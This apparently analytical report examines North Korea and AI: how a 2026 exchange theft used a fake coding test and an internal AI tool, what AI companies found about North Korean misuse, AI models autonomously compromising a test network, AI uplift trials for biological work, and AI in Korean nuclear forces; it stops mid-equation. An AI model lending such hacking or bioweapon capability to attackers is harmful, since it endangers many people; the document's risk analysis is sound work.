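On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange, in the largest cryptocurrency theft in history. North Korea's hackers are the main suspects, and several news reports linked the theft to AI. North Korea has no frontier AI model, so if AI made the theft possible, that would be good evidence that foreign models can make a small hostile state much more dangerous.

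### How the thieves got in

An exchange keeps part of its customers' money in hot wallets, which stay connected to the internet so that withdrawals are quick. Binance's software authorises these withdrawals by signing them with secret keys. Anyone who can send commands to that software can move the money without knowing the keys, so the thieves targeted the engineers who worked on it.

Muncaster (2026) reports in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* that the campaign began in June, when an engineer on the wallet team clicked a malicious search ad and installed a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what the engineer worked on and with whom.

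In September, a second engineer looking for a new job got a message on a recruitment site from someone claiming to be a project director at a company that did not exist. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes several rounds of interviews, including a video call with the company's supposed chief executive. One interviewer shared a social media account full of personal photos to build trust. The engineer then downloaded a coding test onto a work computer. The test contained malware that Binance's security software did not recognise.

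On October 20, the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to get into the machines of two wallet engineers, including the one from June. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the signing software. Within four minutes, five hot wallets had sent 233 million of the cryptocurrency XRP. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) puts the first batch of transfers at almost $400 million. Another $1.4 billion in bitcoin followed, and about 50 more transactions brought the total to $6.34 billion. Binance lost time because its staff had to work out how to revoke the attackers' access during the theft.

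Early reports made the attack look faster than it was. *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (Sabin, 2026) cites an estimate by the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis that the money left in as little as 20 minutes, and another firm's finding that preparations began only 36 hours earlier. Binance later traced the campaign back five months, and *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the withdrawals took nearly four hours. Both withdrawal times could be right if most of the money left early.

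### Who did it, and where the money went

The FBI blamed North Korea two days after the theft. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* reports that the FBI linked it to TraderTraitor, its name for a North Korean hacking campaign and the group behind it. Chainalysis and TRM Labs, another firm that traces cryptocurrency, also named TraderTraitor. Kim Yo Jong, the North Korean leader's sister, denied any role and called the accusation a "grave political provocation", according to The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026). Her denial is weak evidence, because a guilty government would probably issue one too. The attribution is probably right, since the method closely matches earlier thefts by the same group, but the public can't see all the evidence.

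Companies and officials had frozen about $2.85 billion, or 45 percent of the total, by November 3. On November 12, the FBI said it had seized more than $1.2 billion, and the frozen total was more than $2.7 billion, according to the Associated Press's *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026). On November 23, the government announced an action to forfeit more than $1.1 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026).

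Binance has recovered very little of what was stolen. The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) reports that the first recovered assets, about $28 million, arrived on December 2. That is less than half of one percent of the loss. The money was in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. The stablecoin's issuer can move frozen tokens without the holder's consent, but Bitcoin has no issuer that can do this. Customers did not have to wait for the recovery. Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist* reports that Binance had replaced all the stolen assets by November 12.

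On November 22, Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reported a further $2.35 billion in wallets linked to the attack. If none of that money was frozen, about $1.1 billion had moved elsewhere. North Korea's share is harder to estimate. In Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026), the researcher Michael Barnhart says the group usually passes stolen funds straight to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk of a freeze. North Korea may therefore have been paid within days, and the later freezes may have hurt the launderers more than North Korea.

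### Automation, AI and what made the theft possible

Reports often merge three claims about the theft: that the thieves used automation, that they used AI, and that AI made the theft possible.

The transfers were almost certainly automated. The analysis firm Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets, with the money reaching a new wallet every 25 seconds. People working by hand would have had to keep up that pace for about three and a half days without a break. But Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, thinks this was ordinary automation with human oversight, not the work of an AI agent. A program that forwards money as soon as it arrives is simple to write. If Barnhart is right, some of these programs may have belonged to the Chinese launderers.

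The thieves used an AI tool belonging to Binance. The evidence for this is also strong, because Binance disclosed it and had little reason to invent such an embarrassing detail. News reports do not explain what the tool normally did. It may have been able to run commands on other employees' computers or access their credentials, which would fit with Binance rebuilding its access controls afterwards. An ordinary administration tool with the same access might have worked just as well for the thieves.

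It is less clear whether the thieves used any AI of their own. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, stresses that nobody has confirmed that they did. The experts who suspect they did think that AI helped them research targets and deceive employees. Claims Journal's *North Koreans Seen as Likely Hackers in Massive Binance Heist* (2026) traces part of this view to an April report by TRM Labs, which found that recent North Korean attacks took weeks of targeted manipulation, whereas many older ones relied on simply stealing a key. More staff or experience could also explain the change, and TRM Labs itself mentions face-to-face meetings with targets.

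There is better evidence of AI use in a different scheme, FaceStealer, which combined hijacked messaging accounts with deepfake videos to steal $400 million over 18 months. The FBI blamed North Korea for it on November 12. Since North Korean hackers already use AI in other thefts, it would be slightly surprising if the Binance thieves had used none.

The evidence that AI made the theft possible is weak, because the same group had already succeeded with similar methods.

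| Theft | Loss | How the thieves got in | Reported use of AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DMM Bitcoin, May 2024 | $308 million | Fake recruiter's coding test, sent to an employee of a wallet supplier | None |
| Bybit, February 2025 | $1.5 billion | Developer's compromised computer at a wallet supplier | None |
| Binance, October 2026 | $6.3 billion | Fake recruiter's coding test, sent to a Binance engineer | Binance's internal tool; the thieves' own use unconfirmed |

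Bloomberg Law's *FBI Says North Korea Actors Stole $308 Million From Crypto's DMM* (2024) describes the DMM theft. In the Bybit theft, the hackers used the developer's machine to trick the owners of an offline wallet into signing a transfer, according to CryptoSlate's *FBI confirms North Korea-backed Lazarus hackers stole $1.5 billion from Bybit*. The use of fake job offers is also older than modern chatbots. In April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, American agencies warned that TraderTraitor was sending them to cryptocurrency workers.

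Binance lost about four times as much as Bybit, but this doesn't show that the hackers had become four times as capable. Binance is the largest exchange, so its signing software probably controlled more money. The theft might have failed without the internal AI tool, although the thieves already controlled an engineer's computer and had nine days to look for another route. If the tool was essential, the main AI-related mistake was that Binance gave it too much access, which North Korea could have exploited without any AI of its own.

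AI could still increase the number of thefts by making each attempt easier. Binance says it blocked 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, so about one attempt in 58 succeeded. If AI let the same hackers make three times as many attempts at the same success rate, the expected number of breaches would rise from one to three. That rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single success. More attempts would also give defenders more warning, and Binance has since expanded its use of AI to spot unusual behaviour.

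### What the AI companies have found

Google's reports are the most relevant to Binance. In November 2025, Google reported that a North Korean group it calls PUKCHONG, which overlaps with TraderTraitor, had used Google's Gemini model to write code, research software flaws and improve hacking tools. It also said that a different North Korean group had used Gemini to find where wallet programs store their data. In February 2026, Google reported that a third group, known for posing as recruiters, had used the model to study job roles and salaries at defence and cybersecurity companies.

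In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to fix code and research cryptocurrency. In October 2025, it reported more accounts, probably North Korean, that were working on malware and phishing messages. OpenAI concluded that, in general, hackers were using AI to speed up familiar methods and were not gaining new ones. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that it had blocked accounts belonging to a North Korean campaign of fake interviews and infected coding tests before the hackers could send any prompts.

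In 2025, Microsoft suspended 3,000 email accounts belonging to the disguised IT workers, its largest reported action. In March 2026, it reported that North Korean groups were using AI to invent identities, write messages and debug malware, while people still chose the targets.

Together, these reports are fairly good evidence that North Korean hackers use AI for routine work, but they don't show how much faster or more successful AI makes the hackers. Each company also sees only its own services and has an interest in presenting misuse as something it can catch.

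The bans had some benefits. While investigating the accounts it banned in February 2025, OpenAI found web addresses hosting malware that security companies did not yet know about, and it shared the files so that those companies could detect the malware. But no company has shown that a ban prevented a theft. Google disabled PUKCHONG's accounts about a year before the Binance theft, and if the FBI's attribution is right, the overlapping group then stole more than ever. A banned hacker can open another account under a false name or download an open-weight model, so bans matter most while closed models are clearly better at hacking than open ones.

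### What current models can do to a network

The newest closed models are much better at hacking than those in most of these reports. On December 1, 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The two OpenAI models took over the simulated company's network without human help in every run they completed. AISI had strengthened the network's defences and left no deliberate way in. Both models did original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

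Progress has been very fast. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded on this network, and no model had taken over AISI's smaller, weakly defended network until April 2026.

The test conditions limit how far the result applies to a real company. Nobody was defending the network, whereas Binance noticed the June infection and stopped dozens of other attempts. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, which North Korean hackers would have to get around unless they stole the weights. A setup error gave the models extra access at the start, which may have made the task easier. The test measured technical skill, but the Binance thieves got in by deceiving an engineer.

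Even so, such a model could have helped them after that. They took at least four weeks to get from the September coding test to the wallets. A model that can work through a network by itself might cut this to days, which would leave defenders less time to notice the attack. It could also let a small team attack many companies at once.

If open models stay six to ten months behind closed ones in hacking, North Korea will be able to download one as good as GPT-6.2 Astra at this task some time in 2027. It could take longer if Chinese companies keep removing hacking data before they publish their models, as Moonshot says it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In the meantime, companies like Binance can use the better closed models to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

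### From theft to catastrophe

American officials say North Korea uses stolen cryptocurrency to pay for weapons, so the $6.3 billion stolen from Binance could contribute to a global catastrophe. The Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a South Korean state think tank, estimated in 2022 that 33 North Korean missiles had cost between $400 million and $650 million to develop and launch. If North Korea kept $1 billion from the theft, it could pay for another 50 to 80 missiles at that price.

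The effect on global risk is probably much smaller than you would expect from those numbers. North Korea had nuclear weapons and missiles before the theft, and to make more it needs materials, factories and engineers as well as money. The money could matter more for weapons it does not yet have. For a frontier AI model, $1 billion would be more than enough to rent the chips for the training run estimated earlier, but finding a supplier would be harder than paying one.

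A cyberattack could also do harm directly, by disabling hospitals, power or water in many countries at once. North Korea has come closest to this with WannaCry, a program that locked computers' files and demanded a ransom in May 2017. It spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. According to Sabin, it affected hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries. The US Department of Justice later charged a North Korean programmer over WannaCry and the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank.

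WannaCry spread far beyond any target North Korea could plausibly have chosen. It disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England and infected computers at Russia's interior ministry and in China, North Korea's main ally. A British security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped most of the spread within a day by registering a web address he had found in the program, though he did not know beforehand that this would stop it.

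WannaCry's death toll was far below that of a global catastrophe. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found no increase in mortality at the infected English hospitals. To kill a million people, an attack would probably have to shut down essential services across several regions for weeks, and staff can often repair systems or run them by hand within that time.

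AI could make a second WannaCry worse. The first relied on a hacking tool leaked from the US National Security Agency, and Microsoft had published a fix two months before the attack. A model that finds new flaws would remove the need for a leaked tool, and victims would have no fix to install. An attacker could also use a model to check the malware for mistakes like the one Hutchins exploited.

North Korea has little financial reason to launch another attack like WannaCry. WannaCry's ransoms brought in roughly $140,000, while the Binance theft took about 45,000 times as much. The government also relies partly on stolen cryptocurrency, so it needs working exchanges and networks. These reasons for restraint would weaken in a war, or if the leadership thought it was about to lose power. North Korea has also attacked for reasons other than money. CISA's *Guidance on the North Korean Cyber Threat*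 describes North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which damaged thousands of computers in retaliation for a film.

The most plausible route to a global catastrophe may be an attack that one great power blames on another. A mild version of this happened after WannaCry. Because the attack used an American tool, Vladimir Putin publicly named American intelligence as the original source of the virus, though he did not accuse the United States of launching the attack. Hackers also forge evidence. When Russian military hackers disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, they planted clues in their program that pointed to North Korea.

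AI could make such mistakes more likely. Investigators look for habits in how a group writes code and for language errors in its messages, and a language model can remove or imitate both. In the Binance case, they could also follow the stolen money, but a purely destructive attack leaves no such trail. The danger depends heavily on how soon a government must respond. The United States took two days to blame North Korea for the Binance theft and seven months to blame it publicly for WannaCry. A government can wait that long in peacetime, but if the attack hit a power grid or a warning system during a military crisis, leaders might have only hours.

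## North Korea's suspected biological weapons programme and AI

A contagious disease is one of the few weapons with which a small state could directly cause a global disaster. A bomb or a computer virus does limited damage unless its owner has many bombs or the victims are slow to make repairs. Anthrax has a similar limit, because it does not spread readily between people. A contagious pathogen makes more of itself in each victim. If every infected person infects *R* others, then:

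*cases in generation n = first cases × Rⁿ*

With ten initial cases and *R* = 2, an outbreak reaches about 1.3 million cases in the seventeenth generation, which takes less than three months if each generation lasts five days. With *R* = 0.9, the same ten cases lead to about 100 in total before the outbreak dies out. The World Health Organization estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic caused nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. That exceeds Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold of 10 million but is far below a tenth of humanity.

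### What governments allege

In its annual report on arms control, the US State Department (2025) says North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" biological weapons programme. It says the country has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s. In 1987, North Korea joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making or keeping such weapons, but the department says the programme continued.

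The public evidence is mostly about what North Korea could do. The State Department says the country can produce bacteria, viruses and toxins, and can alter genes with CRISPR, a common editing tool. One source for the CRISPR claim is North Korea's State Academy of Sciences, whose researchers trained the small copy of GPT-2. In its public report, the department names no weapons site and gives no figure for stocks, though it notes that classified versions may contain more. It also defines a programme broadly enough to include a leadership-approved research effort that has never produced a usable weapon.

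The report says that China can probably use public AI tools to advance work relevant to biological weapons, but it makes no such claim about North Korea.

South Korea's defence ministry said in its 2022 white paper that the North is believed to be able to produce anthrax, smallpox and plague by itself, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. The ministry has not published a white paper since, though The Korea Times reported in March 2026 that it expected to issue one by the end of that year. Yang, in *North Korea's Countermeasures for Biological and Chemical Weapons Severely Lacking*, cites South Korean and American military authorities who say the North has 13 types of biological weapon.

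Smallpox is the most worrying of the three named diseases for the rest of the world. Plague can spread between people, but early treatment with antibiotics usually cures it. Smallpox killed about three in ten of those it infected, and most people alive today have never had the vaccine. But the world eradicated the disease by 1980, and only two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, officially hold the virus. No government has published proof that North Korea has a secret stock.

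### Why some analysts doubt the claims

In late 2020, the Stimson Center, which runs 38 North, published a review of what the two governments had said over twenty years. The State Department had changed its position several times. The last row of the table adds the State Department's 2025 report.

| Year of report | What the State Department said about North Korea |
| --- | --- |
| 2001 | It has produced biological agents and may have weaponised them |
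| 2005 | It may have a mature offensive programme and weapons ready for use |
| 2010 | The report drops the charge that it is violating the convention |
| 2016 | The report covers only Russia, citing too little information on others |
| 2019 and 2020 | The 2001 charge returns, with an admission of only fragmented insight |
| 2025 | It has an offensive programme and is violating the convention |

South Korean claims have also shifted on whether the North's stockpile includes biological weapons. In 2001 the defence ministry's white paper said the North held 2,500 to 5,000 tons of chemical and biological weapons. A ministry handbook from the same year described the stockpile as chemical only. Financial News' *CWMDC Convenes Amid Trump’s Warning of ‘57 North Korean Nuclear Weapons’* (2026) gives the same range in September 2026, again for chemical agents alone.

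South Korea has not acted as though it expected a biological attack. Its military had not vaccinated its soldiers against anthrax or smallpox by 2020, and in late 2017 the government had 1,350 doses of anthrax vaccine. The United States began vaccinating its troops in Korea against both diseases in 2004, although officials attributed the decision to a larger supply of vaccine. South Korea may have doubted the threat or been slow to respond.

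The Stimson Center concludes that North Korea "may have or have had" a biological weapons programme and that nothing in the official public record shows an advanced one. It points out that American intelligence was wrong about Iraqi biological weapons before the 2003 war.

The record since then is no clearer. In March 2026, American intelligence officials said the North could use biological weapons in a war or a covert attack, according to the Asia Business Daily. That same month, the intelligence director's opening statement to a House committee, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026), mentioned North Korea's weapons of mass destruction but made no specific claim about biological ones.

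North Korea's programme could be large even though there is little public evidence of it. The Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous programme for nearly two decades after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, and Boris Yeltsin admitted it only in 1992. North Korea has probably done some biological weapons research, but it is much less certain that it has a contagious agent that could cause a pandemic.

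### What the experiments with AI found

The best test of whether AI helps people with physical laboratory work is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

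Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Too few people succeeded to rule out a large effect in either direction. The true success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the group with AI, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the group without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that needed genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube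 the most helpful resource.

AI helps much more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices using AI with novices using only the internet on eight sets of biology problems. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, and 47 with scientific backgrounds did the programming tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. In a small trial by Anthropic in 2025, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 scored an average of 63 percent, compared with 25 percent for those with only the internet.

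These results are consistent with each other if a novice's main difficulty is using equipment, which written advice does little to solve. The laboratory trial used models that are now more than a year old. A newer model might make fewer mistakes with sequences or extract more information from a photograph of a failed experiment.

### What AI could do for trained scientists

Government scientists can already grow cells and have years to repeat failed experiments, so they need less of the help that novices got. But they may get more from an AI model in other ways, because they know what to ask and can spot wrong answers.

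Most of the evidence on whether AI could help trained scientists develop biological weapons is indirect. The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, measures the ability to solve practical problems in the laboratory. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22 percent on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 percent. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that trained scientists had made a routine, harmless procedure 79 times as efficient by using changes GPT-5 suggested. Both results suggest that AI can help people who already have some training, but neither shows that it would help a weapons programme succeed.

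An AI model could partly replace the foreign experts whom sanctions keep away from North Korea. It could summarise research in other languages and let a small team work across more fields.

Other obstacles would remain. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a researcher cited in the Stimson Center's review, argues that weapons work needs both staff who can adapt from industrial production and a stable organisation with steady funding. A chatbot does not provide the staff or the organisation. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and still took many years.

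The benefit of AI therefore depends on which stage is hardest. A hypothetical project with four stages that each have a 90 percent chance of success, and a fifth with a 10 percent chance, would succeed 6.6 percent of the time. If AI raised the four easy stages to 97 percent, the total would rise only to 8.9 percent, whereas doubling the chance at the hard stage would double the total to 13 percent. Nobody outside North Korea knows which stage is hardest there, so nobody can say with confidence how much AI would add.

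North Korea's own models, such as the Fountain of Wisdom, probably add very little to the risk, since any published Chinese model is more capable in biology. The suspected programme also predates modern AI by about half a century.

### Reasons not to use such a weapon

A pandemic would probably hurt North Korea badly, because many of its roughly 26 million people are undernourished and its health service is weak. The leadership took Covid-19 so seriously that it closed the border in early 2020, cutting trade with China by about 80 percent that year. The virus got in anyway, and in 2022 the government reported 4.8 million cases of fever. An outbreak that began in South Korea could also spread to the North despite border controls, and it would reach China, on which the North depends for most of its trade.

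The risk of retaliation is a second reason for restraint. Investigators would struggle to tell a deliberate release from a natural outbreak, so a covert attack might avoid retaliation for a while, but the leadership could not count on that. A secret pathogen is also a poor deterrent, and North Korea already has nuclear weapons to deter attacks.

A biological weapon is usually more useful to an army if it stays where it is used. Anthrax can make a port or an airbase unusable, and it is less likely than a contagious agent to be carried back to the attacker's country by wind or refugees. If North Korea reasons this way, its programme is mostly a danger to its neighbours. But states have not always reasoned this way. The Soviet Union weaponised both smallpox and plague, which are contagious. A leadership that expected to die might also not care about the consequences.

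### Accidents

This restraint does not prevent accidents. On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 68 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat. The Soviet Union had been a party to the Biological Weapons Convention for four years, so admitting the cause would have revealed a banned weapons programme.

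The death toll stayed low partly because anthrax does not spread readily between people, so the victims were mostly those who had been downwind of the facility. A similar leak of a contagious agent could have spread to their families and then to passengers on trains leaving the city while officials were still inspecting butchers for contaminated meat.

Something closer to that seems to have happened in 1971, when smallpox broke out in the town of Aralsk after a Soviet weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea. Ten people fell ill and three died. Officials isolated the town and vaccinated tens of thousands of people, and the outside world heard little about it until 2002. Smallpox already had a vaccine, which many residents had received before the outbreak, but a new pathogen would have none.

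A pathogen released by accident can also spread worldwide. In 1977 a strain of influenza reappeared after about twenty years, and many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. By one estimate it killed 700,000 people.

AI could make accidents more likely if it lets laboratory staff attempt work they do not know how to do safely. It could also prevent some accidents by catching mistakes in a plan or replacing some live experiments with simulations. In North Korea, the larger problem may be secrecy, because a scientist who reports a leak could be admitting to a crime or to a programme that the state denies having.

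### Which defences a state can evade

Companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. This screening is still voluntary in many countries, although in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make it compulsory (discussed in SIPRI's *Combating new bioweapon risks*, 2026). Screening works best against individuals, because a government can buy through a legitimate-looking institute or make DNA in its own laboratories. It might slow North Korea but probably would not stop it.

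Refusals and account monitoring by AI companies have a similar weakness. Monitoring can catch a careless state programme, but not one that uses a downloaded model. Kaelber (2026) notes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. North Koreans would have to hide their location too, but so would people in other countries that Anthropic does not serve.

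Developers can make open models somewhat safer by leaving dangerous biology out of the training data. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute did this with a small model and found that a good deal of retraining did not restore the missing knowledge. But the model could still use the missing information if someone included it in a question, and a weapons laboratory would have documents containing it.

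The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal system of inspections, so it is weak against a member that lies. Its members promise to report on their relevant activities every year, and more than 110 of the 186 did so in 2024. North Korea has reported only once, in 1990, when it said it had nothing to report. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) recommends reforms to cover the full range of threats, including AI-enabled ones and attacks on agriculture. Even good reforms would do little about North Korea unless it let inspectors in.

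Defences that work against the disease itself, such as the masks and cleaner indoor air on Toner's list, are much harder for a state to evade. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) argues for building several layers of defence before AI-enabled weapons are clearly effective. South Korea and the United States rehearse their response to a biological attack in an exercise called Adaptive Shield, which they agreed in September 2026 to strengthen. Such preparations can also cause alarm. *North Korea warns US-ROK WMD cooperation could trigger nuclear response* (Reddy, 2026) reports that within a week of the agreement, Pyongyang accused the allies of seeking a nuclear and chemical conflict.

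Disease surveillance allows more time for every other part of the response to an outbreak. If cases double every five days, an outbreak found fifteen days sooner is an eighth of the size. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage or in samples from air travellers, and AI may help them detect weak signals. *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), an article by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina on the site Portside, says AI is already changing how people build surveillance systems.

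Disease surveillance is weakest inside North Korea, where a laboratory accident would first make people ill. In *What Health Diplomacy Can Offer US-DPRK Engagement*, Han and Hong (2026) suggest health cooperation as a practical way for Washington to re-engage with Pyongyang after years of stalled talks. Joint work on ordinary diseases such as tuberculosis might let foreign doctors hear about an unusual one. But North Korea would have to agree, and if it is hiding a weapons programme, it would have good reason to keep those doctors away from the laboratories.

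## AI in the nuclear standoff on the Korean Peninsula

North Korea's nuclear weapons are far better documented than its suspected biological ones. The government openly tests its missiles and has published a law on when it might use its warheads. Both Koreas are adding AI to their armed forces, and the United States, China and Russia each have a defence treaty with one of them, so a mistake on the peninsula could lead to a wider conflict.

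### The forces and the treaties

Han (2026), in *North Korea’s Nuclear Doctrine*, estimates that North Korea had 60 to 100 nuclear weapons in July 2026 and can produce material for another 7 to 18 each year. At that pace it would have about 120 to 260 by mid-2035. Other estimates are lower. In 2025 the Swedish institute SIPRI estimated that the North had about 50 assembled warheads and material for up to 40 more. Missile tests have also become more frequent, with 16 ballistic missile launches in 2026 up to October 12, compared with 6 in all of 2025 (Yi 2026, *North Korea's diversifying missile arsenal complicates South's defense*).

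A law that North Korea passed in September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over the country's nuclear weapons. If an enemy attack endangers Kim's command, the law says that "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" (Davenport, 2022, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*). It also allows a first strike if the leadership judges that an attack on important targets is "on the horizon". Panda (2022), in *North Korea’s New Nuclear Law Drives Nail in the Coffin of Denuclearization*, concludes that the law widened the circumstances for nuclear use without overturning the existing strategy. A revised constitution, published online in November 2026, gives Kim still more power over the nuclear forces, according to Cole (2026), in *North Korea drops new constitution*.

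A strike launched "automatically" would follow a plan that the leadership had decided in advance, and officers with sealed orders, rather than a computer, could launch the missiles. Even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, relied on officers in a bunker. There is no public evidence that North Korea uses AI in its nuclear command. The clause is still dangerous because officers who lost contact with Kim would have to work out whether an enemy had attacked him or the telephone lines had failed.

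South Korea has no nuclear weapons and relies on a conventional strategy with three parts. Kill Chain would destroy the North's missiles when an attack seemed imminent. A missile defence network would intercept any missiles the North still launched. Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation would strike the North's leadership after an attack. *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes*, a 2022 news report, mentions that Kim cited Kill Chain as a sign that the situation was getting worse. Each side can therefore point to the other's plan for striking first as a reason to have its own.

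The United States keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea and promises to defend it, with nuclear weapons if necessary. China promised in a 1961 treaty to give North Korea military help if another state attacks it, and Russia made a similar promise in the treaty of June 2024, which Han calls a de facto military alliance. Both promises depend on who attacked whom. In 2017 the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, argued that China should stay neutral if North Korea fired first at American territory, but should step in if the United States and South Korea struck first and tried to overthrow the North Korean government.

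### What each Korea has tested, claimed and planned

Kim Jong Un called for more military AI at least twice in autumn 2026. On a September tour of munitions factories, he asked for weapons modernised with AI (Reddy, 2026, *Kim Jong Un inspects weapons factories, calls for AI and automation upgrades*). In late October, he visited a drone exhibition, called for "absolute superiority" in drones, and said that high-level AI in unmanned weapons should be a top priority (AsiaOne, 2026, *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use*). These orders show Kim's priorities but provide very little evidence of his engineers' abilities.

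North Korea has attack drones. State media photographs from October appear to show one crashing into a military vehicle and exploding, and others show racks of small attack drones. State media also said that Kim had watched tests of AI-equipped attack drones in March 2025, but a photograph can't show whether software or a human operator steered the drone. AI guidance would be useful to North Korea because a drone that recognises its target can keep going after jamming cuts its radio link. The software can run on a small chip, so the country's shortage of computing power would matter much less than in training a large model. North Korean troops have also seen drone warfare first-hand while fighting for Russia against Ukraine.

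North Korea makes similar claims about missiles. Yi lists a May 2026 test of tactical cruise missiles with "claimed" AI-assisted guidance. On October 3 the North fired an intermediate-range missile, and Kim Yo Jong said it used AI, could change course at low altitude and was impossible to avoid. The Korea Times' *NK leader's sister says intermediate-range strategic missile was launched during firing drill* (2026) also reports a claim that the missile has at least four flight modes.

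The launch happened, but the two sides disagree about how far the missile flew. The Korea Times' *N. Korea's Kim oversees hypersonic missile launch, calls for bolstering war deterrent* (2026) reports that the North claimed 1,000 kilometres and the South measured just over 700. Kim Yo Jong said the gap showed that the South had lost track of the missile. Pyongyang may have exaggerated, or the missile may have flown low enough to drop below the radar's horizon. Népszava's *Hiperszonikus rakétával kísérletezett Észak-Korea, a mesterséges intelligenciát is bevetették* (2026) reports that officials in Seoul did not find the use of AI unusual and thought it too early to judge the weapon. Maas and colleagues point out that militaries have for over 70 years used weapons that find their own targets, starting with torpedoes that followed sound. "AI" may therefore be a new name for fairly ordinary guidance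 software.

South Korea has more data and better chips than the North, and it has concentrated on surveillance. It tested an armed sentry robot at the border around 2010, with a soldier deciding whether to fire. It has since put five military spy satellites into orbit, which should let it photograph key sites in the North about every two hours. That produces far more images than analysts can study closely, so the defence ministry plans to use AI to sort them. Border guards need similar help with camera footage. In February 2021, cameras recorded a North Korean man ten times after he swam to the South, and soldiers missed the first eight.

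The South Korean defence ministry's long-term plan, Defence Innovation 4.0, calls for AI that first recognises objects, then judges situations, and later helps commanders decide. The South is also developing faster weapons. It flew its first hypersonic glide vehicle on October 8, 2026, and The Korea Times' *Defense ministry refutes Pyongyang's claim questioning Seoul's test of hypersonic glide vehicle* (2026) reports that the military plans to turn the technology into a weapon.

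| System | State | Weapon or sensor | Role of AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack drones | North | Tested | Claimed |
| Cruise missiles of May 2026 | North | Tested | Claimed |
| Intermediate-range missile of October 2026 | North | Tested | Claimed |
| Wider use in unmanned weapons | North | Partly built | Ordered |
| Border sentry robot | South | Tested | Tested, with a soldier deciding to fire |
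| Spy satellites | South | In orbit | Planned for sorting images |
| Command support | South | In development | Planned |
| Nuclear command | North | In use | No public evidence |

South Korea's defence minister, Kang Shin-chul, said in November that the South still had stronger conventional forces but that the North was narrowing the gap in science and technology (Park, 2026, *ROK military has upper hand but North Korea is closing gap*).

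### From an ambiguous warning to a first strike

Suppose a mine kills several South Korean soldiers at the border during an allied exercise. The North fears retaliation and moves its mobile missile launchers out of their tunnels to protect them from a strike there. A South Korean satellite photographs the launchers, which would look much the same if the North were preparing to attack.

An AI system now has to say which it is. Let *p* be the share of such movements that are real attack preparations, *d* the share of real ones that the system flags, and *f* the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Then:

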